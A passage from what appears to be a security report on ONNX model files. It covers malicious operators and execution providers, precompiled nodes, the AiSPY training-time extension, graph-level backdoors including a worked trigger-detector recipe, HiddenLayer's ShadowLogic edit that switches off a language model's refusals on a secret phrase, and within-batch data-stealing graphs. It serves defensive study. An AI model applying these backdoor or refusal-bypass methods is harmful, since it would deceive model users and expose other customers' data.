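An operator can hold a second model. *Custom operators* describes a node called `OpenVINO_Wrapper`, which stores a complete digit-recognition model in its attributes, in the format of Intel's OpenVINO software. The kernel extracts that model and runs it with OpenVINO. Someone viewing the ONNX graph sees one node, and the ONNX checker has no rules for the model inside it. The node still needs the wrapper library on the host, but once that is installed, the file determines what OpenVINO parses and runs.

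Clashing operator names can cause wrong results without malice or a memory error. Suppose the company wrote one Calibrate library for the bank, which returns the approval score first, and another for a different client, which returns the refusal score first. Both take and return a tensor of shape [N,2]. If the bank installs the wrong library, the model still loads and runs, but its decisions are reversed.

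ONNX tries to prevent name conflicts between operators with a naming convention for domains and a rule that any change in an operator's behaviour requires a new version. A private developer can ignore both without causing an error, and the node has no standard field for a fingerprint of the library it needs. NVIDIA warns of the same problem for TensorRT and PyTorch models in Triton. Their custom libraries load when the server starts, and Triton can't handle the conflict if two of them use the same name. Triton's setting for ONNX models reduces the danger by attaching a library to one model.

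### The Python operator

PyOp, ONNX Runtime's custom operator for Python, seemed to remove the separation between an operator's name and the code behind it. A node could name a Python module, a class in that module and a method to call. It could also pass strings to the class when the runtime created it. During inference, ONNX Runtime passed the tensors to Python and received the results.

According to ONNX Runtime's *How to use the Python Operator (PyOp)*, before running a model that used PyOp, the user had to build ONNX Runtime from source with the option `--enable_language_interop_ops` and install the resulting package. The user also had to copy the Python module to a place where Python looks for code, because the model file named the module but did not contain it.

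Current ONNX Runtime builds do not support PyOp. The documentation marks it as deprecated, and Changming Sun removed the build option in a source code change titled *Delete pyop*. Sun did this for maintenance reasons, as the code no longer compiled with the latest version of NumPy, Python's numerical library, and only one automated macOS build used the option. The documentation index still lists the PyOp page, which may be partly why people still worry about PyOp.

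PhonkAlphabet's *Vulnerability Report*, published on Hugging Face, claims that PyOp lets a malicious ONNX file run arbitrary Python code. The test requires an environment that supports PyOp, but the instructions install the standard `onnxruntime` package, along with `onnx`, and that package does not support it. The report acknowledges that many production builds disable the operator, and it does not name a build on which the test succeeded.

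The claim is more plausible for an old, specially built copy. Python also searches its standard library for code, so a hostile file might have named a class that was already there instead of relying on the victim to install one. An organisation that still runs such a build should treat model files as programs. For standard current builds, neither this report nor OffSecML's demonstration shows that an ONNX file alone can execute code through a custom operator.

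OffSecML also mentions a trick that doesn't involve operators, in which an attacker gives a pickle file a name ending in `.onnx`. If the victim's program opens the file with PyTorch's `torch.load()`, it may run as a pickle. The danger comes from the choice of loader, since `onnx.load()` would not treat the file as a pickle.

Two features with similar names still exist. ONNX Runtime Extensions, which uses the name `PyOp` in its code, lets a developer register a Python function as a custom operator. The application defines the function, and the node contains only its name. The training package has PythonOp, which ONNX Runtime's *ORTModule_PythonOp_Notes.md* describes as enabled by default. It supports custom PyTorch functions that already work in the user's training program. A scanner that searches for "PyOp" could therefore fail to distinguish the removed feature from a current one.

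### Execution providers and graph optimisers

Custom operators add new operator names, while an execution provider can replace the code that runs standard operators. The provider supplies its own function to compute the result of each subgraph that ONNX Runtime assigns to it.

Some execution providers come with ONNX Runtime, and others are separate shared libraries. ONNX Runtime's *Plugin Execution Provider Libraries* says that the application registers such a library by its path. Registration loads the library and calls one of its functions, so its code runs before the application opens a model, just as with a custom-operator library. The guidance for packaging these plugins also leaves registration to the user.

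After registration, the application can set a general preference, for instance for a neural processing unit (NPU, a chip designed for neural networks), and ONNX Runtime may then select a provider from the registered library without the application requesting it by name. If a malicious provider claimed the toy model's two Gemm nodes, it could return any scores, while the Gemm nodes and weights in the file would be unchanged.

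Graph optimisers work one step earlier, when the runtime rewrites the graph in memory. A hostile optimiser could insert or remove operations without altering the file on disk. Comparing the graph in memory with the one in the file would not show whether the optimiser was hostile, because legitimate optimisation changes the graph too. The optimised graph depends on the runtime version, the execution provider, the optimisation level and the hardware, so there is no single correct version to compare against.

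### Precompiled nodes

Compiling a large model for an NPU can take tens of minutes. To avoid repeating that work, ONNX Runtime can save the compiled result and refer to it from a node called EPContext. EPContext is a contrib operator in the `com.microsoft` domain, so a checking rule that accepts everything from that domain would also accept precompiled nodes.

An ONNX file can, however, carry compiled code in an EPContext node. The node's `ep_cache_context` attribute holds either the compiled data or the path of a separate file, and its `embed_mode` attribute specifies which. ONNX Runtime's *OnnxRuntime EP Context Cache Feature Design* defines both attributes, along with optional fields for the original model's name, the vendor's software version, the hardware and free-form notes.

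The toy model could become a single EPContext node with X as its input and S as its output. A viewer would show that node and its descriptive fields, but not Gemm, Relu or the connections between them. The 26 parameters might also be inside the compiled data. ONNX Runtime's *Session config to create weightless EPContext models during compilation* added an option to keep weights outside, where they appear as ordinary inputs to the node, but the application has to enable it. With the option enabled, an inspector can see the weights but still not the operations that use them.

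An EPContext node whose `main_context` is 0 contains neither the compiled data nor a path to it. One compiled file can hold several graphs, and the provider finds this node's graph through another node. An inspector who examines only this node cannot tell which file it depends on.

Loading begins with the `source` attribute, which identifies the provider that should handle the node. The provider for Qualcomm's QNN software, for example, accepts only nodes marked for QNN. The provider must then check that the compiled data is compatible with the installed driver and software versions, and return an error if it cannot load the data. The attributes include no checksum or signature, so someone can replace a separate compiled file with another compatible one without changing the ONNX file.

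The path raises the same problem as external data. It should be relative to the model and may lead into a subfolder, but each provider builds the full path itself. ONNX Runtime's *Enhance EP context configs in session options and provider options* made the TensorRT provider refuse absolute paths and paths outside the model's folder for security reasons, but that check does not protect other providers.

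How dangerous the compiled data is depends on the vendor's software. The data may end up as instructions for an accelerator rather than as an ordinary program on the host, but the vendor's loader runs on the host and has to interpret bytes that a stranger may have written. Nvidia's provider for TensorRT RTX also compiles the data further when loading it. ONNX Runtime's *Nvidia TensorRT RTX Execution Provider* describes a first stage that produces data usable across several generations of graphics cards, and a second stage that adapts it to the card in the machine.

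ONNX Runtime's *Model Package Support*, added in 2026, makes it harder to know which compiled version of a model will run. It lets a supplier deliver a folder with several versions, some of them precompiled, and ONNX Runtime picks one according to the provider, the device and a compatibility string. Because this selection doesn't take the model's behaviour into account, the bank could approve the version that runs on a test laptop while its server uses another. The format is in its first phase, and the folder layout is not final.

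### AiSPY

A malicious extension can do more on a machine that trains models than on one that only runs them. In *(A)iSpy* (July 2026), Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues describe AiSPY, an extension that poses as a graph optimiser. They assume that the victim has already installed it, perhaps as a package with a plausible name such as `onnx-accelerator`. It runs with an ordinary user's privileges. The two main attacks also need someone outside the machine who shares a secret with the extension. This person can be the extension's author.

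AiSPY's access depends on the software. Training adjusts weights using gradients, numbers that indicate how each weight should change. ONNX Runtime's training tools expose the gradients as named outputs, which AiSPY can read and alter before the training program applies them. In PyTorch, code in the same process has to attach itself to specific points in the training run to get similar access. A TensorRT plugin receives only the tensors it declares as inputs, and only during inference.

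The first attack strengthens a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular pattern in the input activates. The accomplice adds an altered image to the training data, with a wrong label and a faint signal that AiSPY recognises. AiSPY removes the signal, feeds the image into many later training batches and increases its effect on the weights. The team tested this with ResNet-18, an image classifier, and two kinds of trigger: a visible white patch and a barely perceptible warping of the picture. With a single altered image, the share of triggered test images that ended up in the attacker's chosen class rose as follows, averaged over three runs:

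| Training data | Patch alone | Patch with AiSPY | Warp alone | Warp with AiSPY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3% | 97.2% | 3.2% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2% | 94.7% | 1.2% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 0.1% | 92.9% | 1.2% | 92.0% |

The paper's introduction claims success above 97% on all three datasets, but its results support this only for CIFAR-10. The effect is still large in every row. Two filters for finding poisoned training data detected almost nothing when altered images made up 0.5% of the data or less.

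The paper explains the gain with a simple product:

effective share = actual share × replays × gradient scaling

With 200 replays and a scaling factor of 5, an actual share of 0.02% becomes an effective 20%. The paper uses 0.02% for the single-image case, but one image in CIFAR-10's standard 50,000 training images is 0.002%, which the same settings would raise to only 2%. AiSPY can adjust the number of replays to the size of the dataset, and would need 2,000 to reach 20%.

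The second attack steals five training settings, including the learning rate and the optimisation method. AiSPY reads them during training and hides them in the finished weights, spreading each bit over 1,024 weights. Rahaman and colleagues tried this on five language models, from DistilGPT-2 to LLaMA-2-7B, with four text datasets. They recovered every bit in all 57 runs across 19 combinations, and the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, changed by at most 0.0024. In a variant for models that outsiders can only query, nine queries were enough to recover the settings.

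The payload was only 14 bits, which identified one of 7,104 recipes from a list that both sides knew beforehand. The estimate of a stolen recipe's value also looks too high. On one LLaMA-2-7B test, the best recipe gave a perplexity of 11.0, against 385.4 for the "default" settings, but the team had drawn those defaults at random from the list, and an experienced engineer would probably start from something better.

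Most of these experiments used Python scripts. The team then built AiSPY into ONNX Runtime's training engine, version 1.19.2, and obtained the same backdoor results. Both versions started from the same trained model and used the same data and random seed, so the match shows that the attack works in the real engine but adds little independent evidence about how often it succeeds. The ONNX version also hooks into a method inside the training session that the plugin-provider interface doesn't list, though native code in the same process may be able to reach it with little difficulty.

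On CIFAR-10, the clean and attacked ResNet-18 files each had 49 nodes and 42 initializers and were 42.65 MB in size. The paper is less clear about the stolen recipes. It describes a seven-node decoder as part of the exported graph, but later treats it as a separate tool that the attacker keeps. If the nodes were in the graph, a reviewer could find them.

Five malware scanners did not identify the extension as malicious, although some detected generic features such as process creation and packed code. The team acknowledges that there are no public rules for this type of attack, so the test shows a gap in the scanners' coverage. A detector that used timing and activity summaries from the model's layers did no better than chance.

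AiSPY is more worrying for the loan bank if it runs on the company's training machine. The bank could then receive a standard ONNX file with altered weights and run it on clean software, because the attack needs a malicious extension only to create the file.

### What the file can do alone

| Risk | What the file contributes | What else the attack needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model that fails to load | An operator name that the host cannot match | Nothing |
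| Malicious operator library | At most a reason to install the library | The library, registered on the host |
| Bug in an honest library | Hostile attributes or tensors | A vulnerable library that the host already uses |
| Wrong meaning for an operator | A name with more than one implementation | The wrong implementation on the host |
| PyOp | The names of a module and a class | An old special build and a module on the host |
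| Hidden behaviour in an EPContext node | Compiled data, or a path to it | A matching provider and hardware |
| Malicious provider or optimiser | Nothing | The extension, installed on the host |

The need for a second component, shown in the last column, offers less protection when one supplier sends both the model and the library, since a bank that trusts the company enough to run its model will often install its library too. It also offers little protection to a service that registers ONNX Runtime Extensions for every model its customers upload. The service has already installed the second component, so anyone who can upload a file could reach a bug in one of its operators.

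## Editing the graph to change behaviour

An attacker can make the loan model approve the wrong person just by changing which nodes the file contains and how they connect. The edited graph can use only standard operators that the bank's runtime already implements, so the attacker doesn't need to get a malicious operator library or execution provider onto the host.

### Ordinary edits

Engineers routinely edit graphs, often with a few lines of Python. Most edits add, remove or reconnect a node, or replace a constant.

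| Edit | Example in the toy model | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Add | Put a Softmax node after layer2 | The bank receives probabilities instead of raw scores |
| Remove | Delete the Softmax node again | The raw scores return |
| Reconnect | Change layer2's first input from "A" to "H" | The second layer skips the ReLU |
| Replace a constant | Store different numbers in B2 | Every applicant's scores shift by the same amount |

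The bank's program reads an output called S, so to add the Softmax, the engineer renames layer2's output to S0, feeds S0 into the Softmax and names the Softmax's output S. The program runs as before but receives different numbers.

Reconnecting layer2 changes only one string, but without the ReLU the two layers collapse into a single linear formula:

S = X·(W1·W2) + (B1·W2 + B2)

The relu node is still in the file, but nothing uses its output.

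Researchers also edit graphs to study what happens inside a model. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) exposed the intermediate results of two language models as extra outputs. Optimisers rewrite graphs too, and can unintentionally change a model's behaviour. *ShadowLogic* cites a test of the ONNX Optimizer, a tool that simplifies graphs, on more than 500 models. About 9.2% of the optimisations crashed or produced an invalid model, and nearly 30% of the classification networks changed in accuracy.

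### A detector and a path

A graph-level backdoor is hidden behaviour built from nodes and connections instead of trained weights. Research papers usually call it an architectural backdoor. It needs a detector that checks the input for the trigger, and a path through which the detector's result changes the output.

Suppose the toy model's first score stands for approval and the second for refusal, and the bank follows the higher one. Let g be 1 when the third feature equals 7, and 0 otherwise. The edited model computes

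S = S0 + g·(10, 0)

where S0 is the original pair of scores. Five standard nodes are enough:

| Operator | What it computes | Output shape |
|---|---|---|
| Gather | The third column of X | [N,1] |
| Equal | Whether each value is 7 | [N,1] |
| Cast | The answer as a number, g | [N,1] |
| Mul | g·(10, 0) | [N,2] |
| Add | S0 plus the result | [N,2] |

The original model gives one applicant scores of (−2.0, 1.5), and the bank refuses the loan. If the applicant's third feature is 7, the edited model changes the scores to (8.0, 1.5) and the bank approves the loan. W1, B1, W2 and B2 are unchanged, so a checksum of the original weights would still match. The edit adds five nodes and a few small constants, all of which obey the ONNX specification.

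This edit doesn't always work. An applicant with scores of (−6.0, 5.0) would end up with (4.0, 5.0) and still be refused, because the original gap was more than 10. A larger constant would help. The path could also replace the scores, using an operator such as Where, which selects between two tensors according to a Boolean. The output for a triggered input would then not depend on the weights.

The path can also join the network at an earlier layer. It could carry one user's data into another user's result if the runtime processes both users' inputs in the same batch.

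### Why testing misses it

When g is 0, the edited model adds zero to the scores, so it gives the same answers as the original. An accuracy test can therefore reveal the backdoor only if the test data contains the trigger.

The toy trigger might well turn up. If the third feature were the number of years an applicant had lived at the same address, plenty of people would have a 7, and the bank might notice some odd approvals. An attacker would prefer something rarer, such as exact red, green and blue values for one particular pixel. Each value is an 8-bit number with 256 possibilities, so a uniformly random input matches all three with probability

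p = 1/256³ = 1/16,777,216

The chance that at least one of 10,000 such inputs matches is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.06%. The bank would need roughly 11.6 million random inputs for an even chance of seeing the trigger at least once, and each further 8-bit value in the trigger would multiply that number by 256.

Real pictures are not uniformly random. Product photographs often have a pure white pixel in the corner, so a trigger made of one would appear far more often than the formula predicts. A trigger in an unusual colour might never appear.

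### The first architectural backdoors

Most earlier research put backdoors in the weights. In *BadNets* (2017), the attacker adds a trigger to some of the training data and the model learns to respond to it. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) asked whether a network's structure could hold a backdoor instead. They knew of two closely related methods. Goldwasser and colleagues had proposed a component that checks the input for a digital signature, and Li and colleagues had inserted a payload into already compiled networks.

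The team modified image classifiers by replacing a pooling layer, which shrinks the output of earlier layers, with a version that also received the original image through an extra connection. The new layer contained a detector for a small checkerboard. One half of the detector responded strongly to white pixels and the other half to black ones. The layer multiplied the two results, so the product was large only where both colours appeared close together. It then added the product to the network's internal values, which disrupted the computation in all later layers.

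The architectural backdoor had no real advantage over *BadNets* when the victim used the attacker's model directly. The team trained each kind of model 50 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and kept the best result, as an attacker could. With the trigger present, the architectural backdoor cut accuracy from 80.2% to 10.0%, which is no better than guessing, and *BadNets* cut it from 81.2% to 10.1%.

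The backdoors differed in how well they survived further training by the victim. Bober-Irizar and colleagues took backdoored classifiers of German traffic signs and fine-tuned them (continued their training) on Belgian signs. The architectural backdoor remained, while the *BadNets* backdoor faded gradually and a backdoor made by editing weights by hand was gone after one epoch, a single pass through the training data.

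In the next experiment, the attacker supplied a VGG-11 network, a standard image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. The victim kept its structure, reset all the weights to random values and retrained it to recognise faces. The team did this 50 times for each kind of model. The trigger had no more effect on models that had once held a weight backdoor than on models that had never been attacked. In models with the architectural backdoor, the trigger cut accuracy about eightfold, to the level of guessing. These models were also modestly less accurate on ordinary pictures.

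Resetting the weights was certain to erase anything stored in them. The result is still informative because training could have taught the new weights to cancel out the extra path, and it did not. The researchers found that if a detector fires by accident on ordinary training images, the network may learn to subtract its effect. They also used an automated search to find vulnerable architectures, but almost all the backdoors it produced disappeared within a few epochs of fine-tuning. The only backdoors that lasted relied on impossible inputs, such as negative pixel values. The team concluded that a lasting backdoor needs a direct route from input to output with no trainable weights along it, because those weights could learn to block the signal.

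The attacker described by Bober-Irizar and colleagues could not choose which wrong answer the model gave. One retrained model identified every face with the trigger as Will Smith, but nobody could have predicted that before training. They published the peer-reviewed version at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, in 2023.

*Neural Architectural Backdoors* (2022) used a generator that makes a new trigger for each input, rather than a detector designed for one fixed pattern. These triggers are harder to detect with defences that look for a single pattern common to all triggered inputs.

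### Twelve kinds of backdoor

In *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) removed most of the early limits. Their attacker could choose both the trigger and the wrong answer, and could add the backdoor to a finished model. They describe the 2022 design as relying on operations that ONNX does not support, although they label their own picture of it as an ONNX model. They allowed the attacker only common machine-learning components because their threat model assumes that the victim exports the trained network to a format such as ONNX.

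They sort architectural backdoors by three choices:

- The detector uses stored constants, or operators alone.
- The signal travels on a separate path, through the network's own layers, or partly through them and partly around them.
- The backdoor forces a chosen result, or just spoils the correct one.

Two times three times two gives twelve types. The toy backdoor uses a constant, a separate path and a chosen result.

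Langford and colleagues built all twelve types into ResNet-18 and trained the models on CIFAR-10. Every type worked on 100% of triggered images with no loss of accuracy on clean ones. Eleven made the model 3.5% to 8% slower. The twelfth used only operators and sent its signal through the network's own layers to force a chosen class. It took more than 100 times as long to run as the clean model, which a user would notice immediately.

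Clean and backdoored models trained from the same random seed had bit-for-bit identical final weights. The detector never fired on the training data, so the added parts had no effect on training. Comparing the two models' weights would not reveal the backdoor.

The detectors need no unusual operators. The researchers showed that basic arithmetic can imitate a NAND gate, a logical switch that outputs "false" only when both its inputs are "true". NAND gates can be combined to test any logical condition. A search found 1,067 exact ways to build the gate from four operations, so banning a few suspicious operators would not prevent such backdoors.

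Langford and colleagues also prove that one design survives any amount of retraining. Let f(x) be the normal output of the network and d(x) a detector that gives 1 for the trigger and 0 otherwise. The backdoored model computes

f*(x) = f(x)·(1 − d(x))

For a triggered input the bracket is 0, so the output is 0 whatever the weights are. The gradient is also multiplied by 0, so the network learns nothing from triggered examples, even if the victim trains on them with the correct labels.

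The proof assumes a near-perfect detector and an unchanged structure, and this design only blanks the output. The proof does not cover the toy backdoor, which adds to the scores and leaves the gradient intact. If the bank fine-tuned the model on correctly labelled applicants with a 7 in the third column, training could raise their refusal scores and weaken the backdoor.

An attacker can also add a backdoor after training. Langford and colleagues (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2025) trained a clean ResNet-18 to 92.96% accuracy and loaded its weights into backdoored versions of the network. Versions with perfect trigger detectors lost no accuracy, and those with deliberately imprecise detectors lost at most 2.2 percentage points. Adding nodes to a finished ONNX file is the same kind of attack.

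The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) groups the attacks by how the extra logic gets into the model. A person can write it into the design, a compromised compiler can add it, an automated architecture search can produce it, or an attacker can combine these routes.

### HiddenLayer's edited ONNX files

In October 2024 HiddenLayer moved the attack from source code to the stored graph by editing three trained ONNX models, a technique it named ShadowLogic. The company presented it as novel, but Li and colleagues had put payloads into compiled networks in 2021, and Langford and colleagues had added backdoors to trained networks earlier in 2024. HiddenLayer's contribution was to show how easily this works with well-known models in a format that many people consider safe.

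HiddenLayer first edited ResNet, adding a detector that looked for a nearly pure red pixel anywhere in the picture. HiddenLayer then added a red square to eleven pictures, including ones of dogs, a hammer and a parachute, and the edited model labelled all eleven as tench, a kind of fish. The original model still classified them correctly. Some ordinary photographs would probably set off the detector as well.

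Another version needed no added mark, because it changed every "German shepherd" result to "Pomeranian". A test that included pictures of German shepherds would reveal this only if someone checked the results for each class. ResNet has 1,000 classes, so if they were equally common in the test, getting every image in one class wrong would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

In an example from HiddenLayer, an edited graph made YOLO, an object detector for images and video, stop reporting a person whenever a cup was in the same scene. An attacker could trigger this by carrying a mug past a camera. HiddenLayer said there was no loss of performance but gave no measurements.

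The last model was Phi-3 Mini, a small language model from Microsoft. When the prompt contained a secret word, the model produced a sentence that HiddenLayer had chosen. A language model runs once for each token (a word or part of a word) it generates, so the edit also had to carry the backdoor's state from one run to the next.

These demonstrations used only a handful of inputs, so they show that the edits work but give little evidence of how often the triggers would misfire in normal use.

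### ShadowLogic and refusals

In a 2025 paper, Schulz and colleagues, who also work at HiddenLayer, used the technique to switch off a language model's refusals. They built on a finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's activations, the numbers that its layers pass to each other. Shifting the activations along that direction can make a model refuse more or less often.

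To find the direction, Schulz and colleagues ran 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts through each model and averaged the activations for each set. They chose the layer where the two averages differed most and stored that difference as a constant in the ONNX graph. The added nodes apply this constant only when a secret phrase appears in the prompt, so without the phrase the model still refuses harmful requests.

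The attack's success rate on harmful prompts from AdvBench, a public test set, rose from 0% to 62% on Phi-3 and from 0% to 70% on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. The paper's abstract gives a single figure of 60%. Each response took about 1.2% longer, or roughly 5 milliseconds on top of 400, a delay too small to notice in a chat.

Schulz and colleagues do not report how many prompts they used or how they decided that an attack had succeeded. Their evidence that the model behaves normally without the trigger is that its responses looked the same as before. The jump from zero is too big to be an accident, but the exact percentages are less certain than their precision suggests.

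The attack makes most sense when the attacker supplies a model that someone else runs as a service. The attacker could then use the service as an ordinary customer and enter the secret phrase to get answers that other customers cannot. A person who has the file does not need a secret phrase, because they could remove the refusals openly.

Schulz and colleagues reported the technique to the ONNX team. They place the weakness in the model file, not in ONNX Runtime, which runs the edited graph as specified. Software updates fixed the path and memory flaws but would therefore not fix this one. They recommend hashing the whole graph, because checking only the weights would miss the added nodes.

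In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to models that handle both pictures and text. They edited the models' PyTorch source code, not ONNX files, and needed only 32 pairs of prompts to work out the shift in the models' representations. When a harmless question contained the trigger word "image", Qwen3-VL refused to answer every time and LLaVA refused at least 98.7% of the time. A real attacker would need a rarer trigger, because "image" is so common in questions about pictures that ordinary users would set it off.

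The same method made LLaVA and Qwen3-VL label harmful pictures as harmless and misidentify car brands. In BLIP, an image-search model, one version of the method raised the share of top results showing women from 15.2% to 65.1%. It also cut the share of searches that ranked the right picture first from 34.8% to 11.7%, so users might notice that triggered searches had got worse.

### Do the backdoors survive further training?

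HiddenLayer claimed in 2024 that ShadowLogic backdoors persist through fine-tuning, but its post showed no experiment. In *Persistent Backdoors*, also from HiddenLayer, Ring and Divyanshu (2025) tested the claim by backdooring a small network that decides whether a person is in a picture. A red square in the corner was meant to make the network answer "no person". For comparison, they made a weight backdoor by training on mislabelled pictures, then fine-tuned both models on clean data.

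| Model | Accuracy on clean pictures | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.77% | 36.16% |
| Graph-level backdoor | 76.77% | 100% |
| Graph-level backdoor after fine-tuning | 77.43% | 100% |
| Weight backdoor | 67.39% | 73.82% |
| Weight backdoor after fine-tuning | 77.32% | 35.68% |

The first row gives the baseline: the original model, which had no backdoor, scored 36.16% with the red square. After fine-tuning, the model with the weight backdoor scored 35.68%, slightly below that baseline, so the backdoor no longer had a measurable effect. Ring and Divyanshu say only that fine-tuning more than halved the effect.

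The result for the graph-level backdoor is clear, but it covers one small model, one trigger and one short training run. The weight backdoor used for comparison was also weak. It lowered the model's clean accuracy by more than nine points, while the best *BadNets* model in the 2022 experiments lost only 0.2. HiddenLayer sells a scanner for graph-level backdoors, so it has an interest in showing that they last.

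Ring and Divyanshu added the extra logic to the PyTorch source code with ChatGPT's help, then exported the model. The backdoor still worked after conversion to ONNX and then to TensorRT. They fine-tuned a model whose source code already contained the backdoor, so the experiment doesn't cover editing only the exported ONNX file.

The evidence is weaker for language models. Schulz and colleagues say they did not test fine-tuning, but they consider persistence plausible because of the result on the small image network. They also cite that result as evidence that such backdoors survive pruning, the removal of unimportant weights. Ring and Divyanshu report no pruning test. *Exploiting the Vulnerability of Large Language Models via Defense-Aware Architectural Backdoor* (Miah and Bi, 2024) describes a separate design that adds random noise inside a language model when it detects trigger words. Miah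 and Bi report that it survived fine-tuning and retraining in experiments with five language datasets. However, the noise only has to cause damage, which it can do regardless of how the weights change.

The ShadowLogic refusal attack depends much more on the weights. Its stored constant points in the direction that separated harmful from harmless prompts in the original model. Light fine-tuning may leave that direction almost unchanged. If the model were retrained from scratch, the same numbers would probably be meaningless in the new model, so the attack would fail even though the nodes remained. Briglia and colleagues point out that their detector has no trainable parameters and so stays the same during fine-tuning, but this does not show that the shift still has the intended effect. The fixed sentence in Phi-3 Mini should last longer, because that edit reads the input tokens and replaces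 the output directly.

Fine-tuning could also change the added constants if the training software treats them as weights. This would rarely matter in the toy model, because on data without the trigger, g is 0 and so is the gradient for the constants (10, 0). Weight decay, a common setting that pulls trainable numbers slightly towards zero, could still shrink them over a long training run.

Whether the nodes themselves survive depends on what the attacker edited and what the next person builds from:

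| Attacker edits | Next step | Added nodes |
|---|---|---|
| The ONNX file | The bank fine-tunes that graph | Remain |
| The ONNX file | The bank converts the graph to another format | Remain |
| The ONNX file | The company exports the model again from clean source code | Gone |
| The ONNX file | The bank loads the weights into clean source code and exports it | Gone |
| The source code | Someone retrains from scratch with that code | Remain |
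| The source code | The bank rebuilds the model from an independent, clean definition | Gone |

Retraining leaves added nodes in place unless the person doing it also replaces the structure. Exporting the model again from clean source code removes them, even if the weights stay the same. The bank may not be able to do this because it has only the file. It could use a public definition for a standard network such as ResNet, but for a private design it would have to rely on the company for clean code, which doesn't help if the company is the attacker.

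Langford and colleagues found another way to disrupt the backdoors during training. They put small trainable layers before the model's input and after its output. The layer before the input changes the pixel values before they reach the detector, so an exact trigger may no longer match. In their tests, this kept most of the accuracy and stopped the backdoors from working properly.

### Demonstrations and real attacks

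Researchers made all the backdoors described above for experiments. Briglia and colleagues kept their altered model in a private repository and never released it. None of these works reports a graph-level backdoor that a real attacker placed in a published model.

The real incidents mentioned in the papers did not involve edited graphs. HiddenLayer writes that attackers have hidden malicious code in model files to take control of computers, which is the danger associated with formats such as pickle. Briglia and colleagues cite the 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, a software package for working with language models. That incident shows that attackers can tamper with software that AI developers trust, and someone with similar access could replace a model file.

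The lack of known graph-level backdoors is only weak evidence that nobody has tried to insert one. Such a backdoor does not cause a crash. If a 7 in the third input column triggered it and a bank approved one bad loan, the bank would probably treat the approval as an ordinary model error.

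## Graphs that leak data between users in a batch

Servers often process several people's requests in a single run, so a few extra connections in the model's graph can carry one customer's data into another customer's answer. This differs from a backdoor that wrongly approves a loan, which changes the answer to the person who sent the trigger.

### Batched inference

A busy server usually collects requests from several users, stacks them into one tensor, runs the model once and sends each user their own part of the output. This is called batched inference, and it uses expensive hardware such as graphics cards more efficiently, so the server can answer more requests per second.

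The toy model can already work this way, because its input X has shape [N,3]. If two people apply for loans at the same time, the bank can put their figures in the two rows of a 2×3 tensor. The model returns two rows of scores, one for each applicant.

Sharing a run is safe only if each user's output depends on that user's input alone. Security researchers call this property non-interference, or batch isolation when it concerns users in the same batch. Suppose f is the model, and X and X′ are two batches that have the same row i. Isolation requires that

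f(X)ᵢ = f(X′)ᵢ

whatever the other rows contain. The toy model meets this condition, because Gemm multiplies each row by the weights separately and Relu looks at one number at a time. ONNX does not require every model to meet it. A runtime treats the batch dimension like any other, and many standard operators can combine values along it.

### Get, set and steer

Some models break the isolation between users by accident. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token goes to a few of many specialised subnetworks, and in some designs those subnetworks take their tokens from the whole batch. One user's text can then affect how the model handles another's. Yona and colleagues used this to steal other users' prompts, though inefficiently.

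In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) edited ONNX graphs to break the isolation between users in a batch. Their attacker alters the model before someone deploys it, then uses the service as an ordinary customer and sends a request containing a trigger. The added nodes detect the trigger and move data between the rows of the batch.

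In a language model, the detector adds up some of the stored results for tokens the model has already processed and compares the sum with a constant. A trigger at the start of the attacker's prompt therefore stays active until the model finishes its answer.

| Attack | What the added nodes do | Effect | Outcome once the trigger is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get | Copy the victim's output into the attacker's row | The attacker reads the victim's answer, which the victim still receives unchanged | Certain |
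| Set | Copy the attacker's output into the victim's row | The victim receives the answer to the attacker's prompt | Certain |
| Steer | Shift the model's internal activations in a stored direction | The victim's answer moves towards something the attacker wants, such as a refusal | Probable |

Get and set work every time because they only copy numbers. The published get attack copies the model's scores for every possible next token. If the service always picks the highest-scoring token, the attacker and the victim receive the same text. If it picks with some randomness, the two texts may differ in places.

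Neither attack recovers the victim's question, since the model has already processed the prompt by the time the detector finds the trigger. Steering can get around this by making the model repeat the question before answering it. In the examples from Küchler and colleagues, the repeated question appears in the answer sent to the victim, so an attacker would presumably combine steering with a get attack to read the question.

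Steering resembles the refusal attack by Schulz and colleagues, but here one customer's trigger changes the response another customer receives. Steering is less predictable than copying because the model still generates the text from the shifted activations. Küchler and colleagues report a high probability of success and show some handwritten test prompts. When one user of the edited model mentioned a stomach ache, the model replied that it had to report them to the security team for inappropriate language.

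The get and set edits together added only 19 operators to Gemma-2B, a Google language model whose graph has more than 4,000. The file, originally 5.7 GB, grew by 8 KB. A reviewer reading the graph by hand would probably miss the extra operators.

### What the attacker cannot control

The server decides which requests share a batch, so an attacker can send many requests and wait to see whose answers come back, but cannot choose whose requests are batched with theirs. If the bank scores one applicant at a time, the attack fails because each batch contains only that applicant's data.

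Position matters too. The published code for the get attack assumes that the attacker has the first place in the batch and the victim the second. Küchler and colleagues assume elsewhere that a server assigns places at random or without regard to the contents of requests. With eight requests in random order, the attacker would be first one time in eight. A particular victim would be second in one-seventh of those cases, which makes the chance of reaching that person

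1/8 × 1/7 = 1/56

for each shared batch. An attacker who would accept anyone's answer needs only the first place. These odds apply to the simple published design, and they also assume that the attacker has already persuaded someone to deploy the edited file.

### One scale for the whole tensor

A common method of making models faster can accidentally cause a graph to leak in this way, even if nobody has planted a backdoor.

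Quantisation replaces 32-bit floating-point numbers with smaller ones, often 8-bit integers, which take less memory and are faster to process. The software has to choose a scale, which is the size of the step between the values that consecutive integers represent. Dynamic quantisation chooses the scale from the data the model is processing as it runs.

ONNX's *DynamicQuantizeLinear* defines the standard operator for this. It produces a single scale for the entire tensor:

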